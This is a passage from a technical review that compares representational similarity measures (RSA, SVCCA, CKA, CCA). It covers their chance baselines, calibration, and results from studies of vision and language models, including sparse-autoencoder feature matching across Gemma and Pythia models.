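If a layer has d independent units with variance 1, the squared distance between two inputs is a sum of d contributions, one from each unit. Its mean is 2d and, for Gaussian activations, its standard deviation is √(8d), so the relative spread is √(2/d), or 14% for 100 units and 1.4% for 10,000. Gröger and colleagues prove the closely related result that, for a fixed number of inputs, the dot-product table of such a layer approaches a multiple of the identity matrix as the layer gets wider. The inputs' activation vectors then have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another.

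Gröger and colleagues consider two layers in which each unit has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in the other layer and none with any other unit. Linear CKA is ρ² with unlimited inputs, but with a fixed number of inputs it approaches 1 as the layers widen. For example, if ρ is 0.5, the true CKA is 0.25, but 1,000 inputs and layers of 10,000 units give about 0.93. CCA gives exactly 1, because there are more units than inputs. RSA with Pearson correlation and squared distances stays near 0.25, because it subtracts the mean distance and compares only the small differences that remain. In this example, the RSA score is accurate, and the gap comes entirely from having too few inputs.

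RSA can be reliable even when all the distances are nearly equal, because correlation ignores the average distance. Its reliability depends on where the small differences between distances come from. Suppose two layers share ten directions with variance 1, and each also has 1,000 private directions with variance 0.3 that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. Squared distances then vary by only about 5% around their mean, and 90% of that variation comes from the private directions. RSA is about 0.10, and the rank order of the distances in one layer barely predicts their order in the other. With enough inputs to identify the largest components, SVCCA restricted to ten components gives about 1.

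No private direction is large in this example, but together they outweigh the shared ones. The low RSA score is misleading if the private directions are irrelevant to what the network does, but if they contain something that only one network has learned, the score reflects a real difference that SVCCA has removed. More inputs would not show which is the case, because both scores are correct for what they measure.

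### Putting the scores on a common scale

To remove differences in baseline, Gröger and colleagues score many shuffled pairings and find the value τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

where s is the observed score and 1 is the highest possible score. Negative results become zero. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything typical of unrelated layers scores 0. They recommend at least 200 shuffles.

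The correction can be large for CCA. If two layers of 100 units have a mean squared canonical correlation of 0.55 over 1,000 inputs, τ is slightly above 0.10 and the calibrated score is about 0.50. With 200 inputs, τ is slightly above 0.50, and the same raw score gives a calibrated score of about 0.10.

Gröger and colleagues found that subtracting the average shuffled score instead of τ also removed the baseline. In the Gemma comparison, this changes SVCCA from 0.70 to 0.697 and leaves RSA at 0.195, so nearly the whole gap remains.

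Dividing each score by its shuffled average would reveal very little about how similar the layers are, because RSA's expected baseline is zero and its ratio would depend mainly on how close the shuffled average happened to fall to zero. SVCCA would be about 78 times its baseline and RSA about 445 times, which would make RSA look like the stronger result. However, RSA's baseline of 0.000438 is a chance result from ten shuffles. Another ten might have averaged 0.00004 or −0.0004, which would make the ratio several thousand or negative.

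Dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores is more stable, because the standard deviation is not close to zero. But the result grows with the number of inputs even if the similarity stays the same, so it measures the strength of the evidence against chance. Gröger and colleagues also found that it behaved badly for measures whose shuffled scores are skewed, such as CKA in wide layers.

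Calibration aligns the ends of the two scales but not the values in between. With plenty of inputs, it leaves a mean CCA score of 0.7 and an RSA score of 0.49 unchanged, a difference that squaring alone can produce. The lower RSA score therefore does not mean less similarity, even after calibration. Gröger and colleagues avoid comparing the sizes of scores from different measures and instead look at how each measure changes from model to model.

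Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, so deeper networks can look more alike just because they have more pairs of layers to compare. In simulations with unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA score rose as depth increased from 2 to 128 layers, and that correcting each pair separately did not remove the rise. They correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all the layers of one network, finding the best match again, and using the best scores from these shuffles to set τ.

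### Which similarities survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues developed the method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that networks represent the world more similarly as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. They repeated the original test on 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the baselines differed greatly between pairs.

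For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with a ranking of the language models by ability. A high correlation means more capable language models score as more similar to the vision models. They compared CKA and other global measures with measures of local neighbourhoods. The simplest local measure finds the ten nearest neighbours of each input in both layers and reports the share of neighbours the two layers have in common. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, whatever the width of the layers.

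| Measure | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with the diagonal bias removed | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (rotates one layer to fit the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After calibration, the global measures lost much of their upward trend, while the local one kept nearly all of it. SVCCA, tested on fewer models, also lost its upward trend. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent global convergence came largely from width and depth. Some of the global trend remains, with positive correlations of 0.45 and 0.39, and all 204 pairs are still significantly similar by both kinds of measure.

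The local agreement was about which inputs are neighbours, not how close they are. To test this, Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that counts only very short distances. After calibration, its scores fell from near 1 to about zero and were no longer significant for most pairs.

The table of trends does not include RSA, whose baseline is already near zero. The neighbour result still matters for interpreting RSA, because an RSA score is a correlation over every pair of inputs. With 1,024 inputs and ten nearest neighbours for each, neighbour pairs make up at most about 2% of the distances. Two networks can agree well on those pairs and still get a low RSA score if they arrange the rest differently.

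## What have RSA and SVCCA reported on the same layers?

The SVCCA score of 0.70 and the RSA score of 0.195 come from experiments by Lan and colleagues, who used both measures on the same layers of several pairs of language models. They wanted to know whether different models learn similar features, where a feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to one concept. They first published the work in October 2024 as *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, and by May 2025 they had retitled it and added more models.

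Single units are a poor guide to this, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Lan and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a layer's activations x as

x̂ = W′σ(Wx + b)

The encoder weights W and constants b turn the activations into a list of numbers, one for each feature. The function σ sets most of these to zero, and the decoder W′ rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the remaining features' directions, which are columns of W′. Each column has one entry for each unit in the layer. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 features, although each layer has only 2,304 units.

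### Comparing features instead of inputs

The comparison has four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how strongly each feature responds to each token. For the Gemma models, the text had 22,500 tokens from web pages.
2. For each feature in one model, find the feature in the other whose responses correlate with it most strongly.
3. Discard pairs that probably do not represent the same concept.
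4. Put the decoder directions of the remaining pairs into two matrices, with the two members of each pair in the same row, and compute SVCCA and RSA.

The text serves only to match features across the two models. The rows of the two matrices are features, not inputs, so RSA here compares distances between feature directions. If the features for "king" and "queen" point in similar directions in one model, a high RSA score requires the features matched to them in the other model to point in similar directions too.

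Both formulas work on any two matrices with matching rows, so the earlier results about stretching and squaring still apply when the rows are features instead of inputs. But researchers have to estimate which features match, whereas they know which inputs do, and errors in that estimate affect both scores.

It is unclear which distance Lan and colleagues used for RSA. They name Pearson correlation as the inner function and Spearman correlation as the outer one, but also state that they computed the RDMs with Euclidean distance. The choice may have little effect on the score. If every feature direction has length one, as SAE training commonly ensures, the squared Euclidean distance between x and y is 2 − 2x·y. Euclidean and cosine distance then rank the pairs in the same order, so they give the same Spearman score. Correlation distance is cosine distance computed after subtracting each row's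 mean, which is usually close to zero in a row with thousands of positive and negative entries.

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, repeated the comparison on the same two Gemma models. They found no statistically significant difference between Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, though they may be referring to the matching step instead of the RDMs.

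### SVCCA scores are more than three times as high

The scores of 0.70 and 0.195 both compare layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. Their near-zero baselines come from ten random pairings, so the p-value can't be below 1/11, or about 0.09. But with thousands of features, a random pairing is very unlikely to come near either score.

The table adds two other comparisons:

| Layers compared | SVCCA | RSA |
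|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B layer 11 and Gemma-2-9B layer 21 | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, highest score for any pair of layers | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-1-2B layer 12 and the same layer after fine-tuning to follow instructions | 0.84 | 0.25 |

In the second row, from Son and colleagues, the SVCCA score was highest for layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Middle layers generally scored 0.64 to 0.71 by SVCCA and 0.15 to 0.20 by RSA. Early layers scored about 0.35 by SVCCA, and RSA scores stayed below 0.08 for both early and late layers. These results show that the procedure is repeatable, but they are not independent evidence about language models in general, because Son and colleagues used the same two models and nearly the same method.

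The best-matching layers are much the same by RSA and SVCCA. In both studies of the Gemma-2 models, the middle layers have the highest scores by either measure. Lan and colleagues found the same with two smaller models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. Layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70m best matched layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer Pythia-160m.

RSA gave lower similarity scores than SVCCA for the same layers. Lan and colleagues took the lower scores to suggest "a relatively weaker similarity in terms of pairwise differences". On this reading, the two models' features vary along similar directions, but the distances between features agree less well.

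This reading treats the two scores as if they were on the same scale. Squaring 0.70 gives about 0.49, so squaring does not explain the further drop to 0.195.

In all three rows of the table, the RSA score is between 0.35 and 0.41 times the square of the SVCCA score. The early layers also fit this pattern, which predicts an RSA score of about 0.05 (0.4 × 0.35²), below the reported limit of 0.08. If SVCCA were 3.4 times as high as RSA everywhere, the early layers would have an RSA score of about 0.10, above that limit. Squaring therefore seems to account for part of the gap, with something else multiplying the result by about 0.4, but a few comparisons of closely related models are weak evidence for a rule.

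### How many directions does the SVCCA score cover?

One candidate for the remaining factor is the number of directions that went into the SVCCA score, which Lan and colleagues do not report.

The SVCCA comparisons must have kept far fewer than all of the directions. For layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,048 and 2,304 units, 3,553 pairs of features remained after filtering. CCA on all the directions would have given randomly paired features a mean squared correlation of about 2,304/3,552, or 0.65, but the random pairings scored close to zero.

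The random scores for small groups of Pythia features matched the formula for a single direction from each model, √(2/(π(n − 1))) for n features. Several other results point the same way:

- Lan and colleagues also scored six groups of features in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. The groups had from 21 to 228 features, and the random scores ranged from 0.17 down to 0.06. All six are within 0.02 of the formula. For the group of 36 features, for example, the random score was 0.15. One direction would give 0.13 and two would give 0.19.
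- When they compared Gemma-1-2B with its fine-tuned version, about half of the 16,384 features remained, and random pairings averaged 0.008. For 8,192 features, the formula gives 0.009 for one direction, while two directions would give about 0.013.
- For one pair of Pythia layers, the score of the real pairing was only 0.03, with 7,788 pairs of features. If SVCCA had averaged over 100 directions, chance alone would have given about 0.10.
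- Son and colleagues report a score of 0.03 for a combined group of country and people features, when random pairings averaged 0.13. With one direction, about one random pairing in seven would score this low. With many directions, chance scores would cluster around their average, and such a low score would be rare. (Their p-value of 0.02 for this result is puzzling, because most random pairings should score higher than 0.03.)

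This is an inference, but it is hard to explain all these numbers another way. If it is correct, the score of 0.70 reflects only the direction along which each model's features vary most.

This one direction could then account for almost all of the RSA score of 0.195, or other directions could account for most of it. Under the approximation used earlier for squared distances, a direction contributes its squared correlation multiplied by its share of the sum of squared variances. If the correlation is 0.70 and the share is 40%, the contribution is 0.49 × 0.40, or about 0.196, which is the whole RSA score. If the share is 5%, the contribution is about 0.02, so the models must also agree along other directions that SVCCA left out.

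A share of 40% is less extreme than it sounds, because squaring gives large variances more weight. In a layer with 1,000 directions, a leading direction would have this share if it accounted for 2.5% of the total variance and the others were equal. Lan and colleagues do not report these variances, so we cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. In the second case, their interpretation would be nearly backwards, because the distances would reflect agreement that the SVCCA score did not capture.

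### Groups of related features

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features that respond to related words, such as names of emotions. They put a feature in a group if one of the five tokens that activated it most strongly was on the group's word list. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, they give both scores for six groups:

| Group | Features | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
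| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

SVCCA scores are higher than RSA scores in every group, but the two measures rank the groups differently. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores is zero. Countries rank second by SVCCA and near the bottom by RSA, while nature ties for last by SVCCA and ranks second by RSA. The RSA score is 0.19 times the squared SVCCA score for countries and 0.88 times for nature, so the factor of about 0.4 for whole layers does not hold for these groups. Six groups are too few to show that the measures are unrelated in general, and calendar is a subset of time, so those two rows are not independent.

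A seventh group, of 32 features that respond to names of months, has an RSA score of 0.76. Lan and colleagues leave this group out of their table of SVCCA scores, but its RSA score is higher than the SVCCA score of every group above except emotions. With only twelve months, some of the features must share a month, and we expect those features to be close together in both models. But this can't explain the whole score. If the features are spread evenly over the months, only about 6% of the pairs share one, and agreement on those pairs alone would give a Spearman score of about 0.16. The two models probably also agree about which months, or which uses of their names, are most alike. RSA can therefore be high in this kind of comparison when both models arrange the features similarly.

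As a baseline, Lan and colleagues also drew random sets of features of the same size from each model, matched them by correlation and scored them. Every group scored higher than the random sets. However, this test is easy to pass because the random sets contain hardly any true matches. Even if every one of the 32,768 features in one Pythia model had a true partner in the other, two random sets of 228 features would contain only about 1.6 true pairs on average. A harder test, which Lan and colleagues suggest for future work, would pair random features with their best matches from the whole of the other model.

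### What matching and filtering do to the scores

In the comparison of Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B above, Lan and colleagues started with 16,384 features. They removed features that responded to punctuation, spaces or padding, which left 4,214, and then removed cases in which several features had the same partner, which left 3,553. They also required paired features to share at least one of their five most activating tokens.

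They removed the punctuation features because the matching step often pairs them wrongly. For example, a feature that responds at an exclamation mark may represent a person's name earlier in the sentence, while its partner may represent food. The two features correlate because both respond at the exclamation mark.

An experiment with two SAEs on the same small model, which was trained to write children's stories, supports this. SVCCA gave a similarity of 0.73 with all the matched features. Removing those that responded to full stops and padding raised the score to 0.94, but removing those that responded to seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. The increase therefore came from removing a particular kind of feature, not from having fewer features.

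Allowing several features to share a partner usually lowers both scores slightly. In the experiments of Son and colleagues, it reduced the highest SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.69 and the highest RSA score from 0.22 to about 0.20. The effect was much larger for layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, where removing shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. This would make sense if SVCCA used only one direction, because many copies of the same row can change which direction has the most variance.

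Wrong matches lower RSA more than they lower the correlation along any one direction. If a fraction q of the features have the right partner and the rest have a random one, that correlation is q times what it would be with perfect matching. RSA compares distances, each between two features, and both have the right partner only q² of the time, so RSA is multiplied by about q². If two layers were identical but only 70% of the features had the right partner, a single direction would correlate at 0.70 and RSA would be about 0.49.

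Random mistakes thus have the same effect as squaring and cannot explain an RSA score of 0.195, but mistakes that pair a feature with a related one could. If the direction of greatest variance separates features into broad topics, and most wrong partners come from the right topic, positions along this direction would still correlate well, but the finer distances within each topic would be scrambled. This seems plausible because the matching step compares features by the tokens they respond to, so it tends to pair related ones.

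Lan and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the SAEs in their main Pythia comparison, which came from the research group EleutherAI. With the less thoroughly trained SAEs, some Pythia layers still had moderately high SVCCA scores but very low RSA scores, which fits the near-miss explanation. Recomputing RSA on only the most strongly correlated pairs would test this explanation directly. If near misses are responsible, the score should rise.

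Filtering also makes both scores unrepresentative of the whole layer, because it selects features that already behave alike. Comparing the scores with those from random pairings does not correct for this, because the random pairings use the same selected features. Lan and colleagues do not expect the complete sets of features to match, and argue only that the models share some highly similar subspaces.

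### Two autoencoders on the same layer

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find different features in the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. In one case, with 131,000 features for a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both SAEs. EleutherAI matched the features of pairs of SAEs and found that the similarities formed two clusters, one high and one low. Many features therefore seem to have no real counterpart, so matching each feature to the most similar one available will produce many false matches.

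Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs within a single model. An SAE compared with itself scored 0.99 to 1 by both measures, as expected. Two SAEs trained on the same layers of Pythia-70m from different random starts had an average similarity of only 0.376. When they compared one of their own SAEs with EleutherAI's for the same layer, they found almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4. Since each comparison used the same layer, the low scores came entirely from the SAEs and the matching. Their own SAEs were not very good, which probably lowered the scores further, but a low score between two models need not mean that the models' layers are different.

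*Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, makes the stronger claim that separately trained models learn the same features up to an unknown rotation. Its evidence comes from a toy model and nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. If correctly matched features differed only by a rotation, their RSA score would be 1. The scores for the Gemma models are much lower, so a rotation alone cannot account for the differences between the features that Lan and colleagues compared. This does not refute the post's claim, because the Gemma models differ in size and their features are only partly matched.

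Gemma-1-2B and its fine-tuned copy had an RSA score of only 0.25, not far above the 0.195 for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. We would expect the fine-tuned copy to be much more like the original than two models of different sizes are like each other, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights. Part of the low score may reflect real changes from fine-tuning. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found that SAEs from the original model worked significantly worse on a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2b, apparently the same first-generation model, but still worked reasonably well on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. How well an SAE transferred depended closely on how similar the two versions' activations were.

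Even so, if a model and its own fine-tuned copy reach only 0.25, the practical maximum for this procedure is probably far below 1. An RSA score of 0.195 between two models of different sizes is then weak evidence that their features are arranged differently. To find out how weak, one would need to train several SAEs on each layer, match them the same way and compute the RSA scores between SAEs from the same layer.

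## Which measure better tracks what networks do?

Researchers can't check a similarity score of 0.70 or 0.195 against a known correct value, because there is no independent record of how similar two trained layers are. But they can test a measure on cases where they already know part of the answer, such as which layers correspond, which models make the same mistakes, or which models share a design. Nearly all of these tests use only the order of the scores, so passing them shows that a measure ranks pairs of networks sensibly but doesn't establish what any particular score means.

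### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test of similarity measures in 2019. If two networks differ only in their random initialization, each layer of one should most resemble the layer at the same position in the other. They trained ten image networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10, left the output layer out of the comparison, and counted how often the highest-scoring layer was the one at the same position. Guessing among the nine remaining layers would succeed about 11% of the time. They ran the same test on the translation Transformers described earlier, where guessing among 12 blocks would succeed about 8% of the time.

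The table gives the percentage of correct matches. For the Transformers, it shows results from two points in each block: just after the attention or feed-forward step, and after the network adds that step's output back to its input.

| Measure | Image networks | Transformers, after the step | Transformers, after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean square | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
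| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean square | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

On the image networks, linear CKA was almost always right, while the subspace methods did about as well as guessing or worse. Differences in layer width probably explain much of this gap. If each position in a grid counts as a unit, the first layers have 16,384 units and the last has 64. With 50,000 training images as inputs, chance alone gives a mean squared canonical correlation of 0.33 in any comparison with a 16,384-unit layer, but at most 0.08 between layers of up to 4,096 units. CCA therefore gives higher scores to wide layers whether or not they correspond. The chance level of linear CKA depends on a layer's effective number of dimensions, which can be far smaller than its width.

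All the Transformer layers have the same width, so this bias disappears, and every measure did much better than guessing. Mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points in the block that Kornblith and colleagues examined, and averaged about 92% over all four, compared with about 83% for linear CKA. The 99.3% result is strong evidence for CKA when layers differ greatly in width, but it doesn't show that CKA matches layers better in general.

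Linear CKA did worst after the addition step, possibly because each block passes its input to the next, so neighbouring layers share their largest directions and differ mainly in smaller ones, which barely affect CKA. A nonlinear version of CKA reached 98.1% accuracy at the same point, but only with a suitable setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance. Halving that setting lowered accuracy to 76.2%.

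Kornblith and colleagues did not include RSA in the test. One centred form of RSA is equivalent to linear CKA, so it would have had the same accuracy. Rank-based RSA, which is more common, could have done better or worse.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also compared CKA with how useful each layer was for classification. It measured the similarity between layers of the same image network after repeating the network's layers two, four or eight times. In the deepest version, CKA rated more than half of the layers as very similar to the last one. A simple classifier trained on each layer in turn stopped improving less than halfway through that network, so CKA was correct in showing that the later layers added nothing useful. The whole network was also less accurate than the original (91.9% against 94.1%).

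### Do similar networks make the same mistakes?

A more direct approach is to compare similarity scores with behaviour. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, using 19 vision models, some of them untrained, and 20 sets of images. The sets included ordinary photographs, sketches, silhouettes and distorted images, as well as images for new tasks such as recognising flowers or faces.

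For each set, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations from the last layer before its output. They then compared the classifiers' answers on images held back from training, using nine measures of behavioural similarity. These covered how strongly the classifiers favoured each class, which classes they confused, and which images they got wrong. Finally, they correlated behavioural similarity with representational similarity across pairs of models.

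| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Procrustes rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible. Linear predictivity uses regression to predict each unit in one layer from all the units in the other. RSA, computed with correlation distance for the RDMs and Kendall's rank correlation to compare them, ranked third of the eight measures. The test did not include SVCCA or PWCCA.

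The low result for CCA is hard to interpret because there were too few images. Most of the sets had between 160 and 1,500 images, while ten of the 13 layers whose widths Bo and colleagues list had at least 2,048 units. Unless many of those units were redundant, nearly every pair of models would have had a CCA score of 1, so CCA could hardly have tracked differences in behaviour. CCA might have done better in a test with far more images.

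The untrained models also affect the ranking. All nine behavioural measures clearly separated trained from untrained models, and the three similarity measures that tracked behaviour best were also the three that separated those groups best. A measure could therefore do well by detecting whether a model had been trained, even if it was poor at identifying which trained models make the same mistakes. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse distinctions and did not examine small design changes or different random starts.

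The results do not seem to depend much on the choice of layer. Similarities between models at three earlier depths had an average correlation of 0.86 with those at the last layer. However, the results rest on the assumption that a linear classifier is a fair stand-in for behaviour. A system that read only a few units would depend on details that a rotation destroys, so measures that match individual units would do better.

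We should not expect even a perfect measure to have a correlation of 1 with behaviour. Bo and colleagues point out that large networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, and a measure that detects those differences is working correctly.

### Telling families of models apart

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested whether similarity measures can be used to tell apart models that were built differently. They compared 35 vision models from six families. Two families were convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, and two were Transformers. One family of each pair learned from labelled images and the other from unlabelled ones. The remaining two families, ConvNeXt and Swin, each combine ideas from both designs. All 35 models learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so differences in training data could not separate them.

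A good measure on this test gives higher scores to pairs from the same family than to pairs from different families. The main summary was

d′ = (mean within families − mean between families) / √(average of the two variances)

If pairs within a family score 0.6 on average, pairs from different families score 0.3, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1, then d′ is 3. Rescaling all the scores or adding a constant to them doesn't change d′, so d′ allows a fair comparison between measures with different scales.

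*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* repeated the test on the same 35 models and added linear CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA. This makes it a direct test of RSA against subspace methods. The table gives the average d′ in each study:

| Measure | *Measuring the Measures* | *Comparing and Integrating* |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.79 | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | not tested | 3.91 |
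| Soft matching | 3.61 | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.38 | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | not tested | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | not tested | 1.02 |

Soft matching pairs individual units, but it can split one unit's match among several units when the layers differ in width. Among the measures that fit one layer to the other, d′ falls as the fit becomes more flexible. It is highest for pairing units, lower for rotating the layer, and lowest for applying any linear map.

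RSA ranked highest in both studies, although Wu and colleagues compared the RDMs by Spearman correlation and the later study used correlation distance and Pearson correlation. RSA's lead over linear CKA is too small to matter, but its lead over SVCCA is large. A shortage of images is a less convincing explanation for that gap here, because the ImageNet validation set (images held back from training) has 50,000 images and the layers have at most a few thousand units. The pattern was similar on three other image sets.

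An average d′ can hide large differences between families of models. In *Measuring the Measures*, RSA separated ConvNeXt from the convolutional networks trained without labels with a d′ of 9.94. But for the five comparisons that involve Transformers trained without labels, its average was about 1.1, the lowest of the four measures. Linear predictivity averaged 1.3 on the same comparisons, and soft matching averaged 2.0. These Transformers were trained with quite different methods, so they may not resemble one another much. Still, RSA's overall average gives a researcher who studies such models little reason to choose it.

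Wu and colleagues also calculated the probability that a randomly chosen pair from the same family scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from different families. This measure gives less weight than d′ to a few very large separations. RSA scored 0.912, soft matching 0.909, Procrustes 0.899 and linear predictivity 0.811, so the top three are much closer on this measure than on d′.

A high d′ also doesn't show that a measure tracks what the models do. Bo and colleagues found that behaviour hardly distinguished convolutional networks from Transformers, with a d′ of at most 0.61 for any behavioural measure. A similarity measure that separates these designs sharply must be picking up something that makes little difference to the models' answers. Such a measure is useful for identifying a model's design, but it could distract someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes. In the same study,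 soft matching separated designs best, while Procrustes was best at separating trained models from untrained ones and at tracking behaviour.

*Comparing and Integrating* also tested the measures on brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. A good measure should score the same visual region in two people as more similar than two different regions. Measures of geometry and of individual units again did better than flexible linear maps. The study left out SVCCA and PWCCA because having many more voxels than images inflated their scores. Among the single measures, RSA and linear CKA came closest to recovering the known order of the visual regions from early to late processing.

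The study then combined the measures using similarity network fusion. This method turns each measure's scores into a network that links similar models, then repeatedly updates each network using the average of the others. Links supported by several measures become stronger, while weak links supported by only one tend to fade. The combined scores had a d′ of 12.42 for the vision models, about three times that of the best single measure. Averaging the measures gave a much lower d′.

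Part of that increase probably comes from the method, because fusion pulls together models that share neighbours, which makes scores within a group more alike and raises d′. The combined scores do not reproduce the original families exactly. When the study grouped the models by their ImageNet scores, those trained without labels mostly grouped together across the two designs, while ConvNeXt and Swin joined models trained to fill in missing parts of images. The study recommends the combined score for finding broad groups, and single measures for working out why two models are alike.

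### What CKA and CCA imply about linear readouts

These tests show which measures agree with behaviour, but not why. The decoding account of Harvey and colleagues supplies part of the reason. As explained earlier, it fits a linear readout to each layer for the same target z and compares the outputs. With n inputs and penalty matrix G, the best readout from activation matrix X is K_X z, where

K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n

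K_Y is the corresponding table for the other layer. The agreement between the two readouts is the sum of the products of their values, or zᵀK_XK_Y z. Averaging over many targets gives

average agreement = trace(K_X K_z K_Y)

where the trace is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. K_z is a table of the average products between the target's values for each pair of inputs. If the target values are uncorrelated and have variance 1, K_z is the identity matrix and drops out. The normalised result is then linear CKA or the mean squared canonical correlation, depending on the penalty.

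A high CKA score implies that readouts trained separately on the two layers will usually give similar outputs if training penalizes large weights. A high CCA score implies the same for training without that penalty. Neither score implies that the readouts will be accurate, or that a readout trained on one layer will work on the other without retraining.

The average can hide large differences between targets. Layers A and B from the four-point example have a CKA of 0.22, but their readouts have a cosine similarity of 1 if the target follows either component alone and 0.22 if it mixes the two equally. If a network only ever needs one component at a time, its readouts from A and B would match despite the low CKA.

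Two layers with a reasonably high score can also have negatively correlated readouts for some targets. Suppose each layer has one unit, x in the first and y in the second, and the units have a correlation of 0.7, so CKA is 0.49. Each readout is its unit multiplied by a positive or negative weight. For the target x, both weights are positive and the readouts correlate at 0.7. For the target x − y (with x and y scaled to equal length), the weights have opposite signs and the readouts correlate at −0.7. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the best and worst cases as well as the average. These would be worth reporting when a single bad disagreement matters.

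It is unrealistic to assume uncorrelated targets for most networks. A classifier assigns the same value to every photograph of a dog, so its targets are strongly correlated across inputs. Putting the classes into K_z would measure agreement only on the distinctions the task requires. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixed sets of targets for future work.

The behavioural test by Bo and colleagues resembles this setting because they trained a separate linear classifier on each model and compared the classifiers' answers. This resemblance makes the strong result for linear CKA less surprising. It also suggests that CCA could predict agreement well if the classifiers had no penalty on large weights and there were many more images than units.

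Procrustes, which did slightly better than CKA, is a stricter measure. Harvey and colleagues prove that if a rotation nearly aligns two suitably scaled layers, their readouts must also be close on average. But two layers can be far apart by Procrustes and still support nearly the same readouts, because many small differences rarely matter for any one target. With their scaling, the Procrustes distance runs from 0 to about 1.41. At a distance of 1, the average squared difference between readouts is between 0.5 and 1.5 if the difference between K_X and K_Y is spread over two dimensions, but only between 0.02 and 0.06 if it is spread over 50.

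The account applies only to the centred form of RSA that equals linear CKA. Ranking the distances or using correlation distance changes the score in ways that have no simple interpretation as agreement between readouts.

### When a hard task fixes the units

Yamins and Nayebi ask when the choice of measure stops mattering. They start from the contravariance principle, an informal idea that Cao and Yamins published in 2024. Under this principle, a harder task has fewer solutions for a network of fixed size, so two networks that solve it are more likely to be alike. *Contravariance Theory* turns the principle into theorems about two levels of similarity. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one into the other without losing information. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one is a scaled copy of a unit in the other.

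Weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment of the units that the task uses at the earlier layer. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a unit counts as used if the value it receives is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. Otherwise, a linear map could do everything the unit does.

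To see why, suppose one network has two units with inputs u and v, and the other has two units with inputs u + v and u − v. The two sets of inputs are weakly aligned, as in the example at the start. But a ReLU unit's response bends where its input crosses zero, so the first network's responses bend at u = 0 and v = 0, while the second's bend at u = −v and u = v. A linear map cannot move these bends, so if the next layer uses all the units, the two next layers cannot be weakly aligned. Weak alignment between the next layers therefore requires the units to match.

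The theorem measures the difficulty of a task by m, the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given design can solve it to a required accuracy. If layer A has d units, then

share of A's units with an exact match ≥ m/d

For example, if a layer must use at least 60 of its 100 units to do a task, at least 60% of its units must have an exact match. If the layer has 1,000 units, the guarantee falls to 6%. The result is therefore strongest for networks with little spare capacity. For a large trained network, nobody knows the minimum number of units needed, and the layer may have far more.

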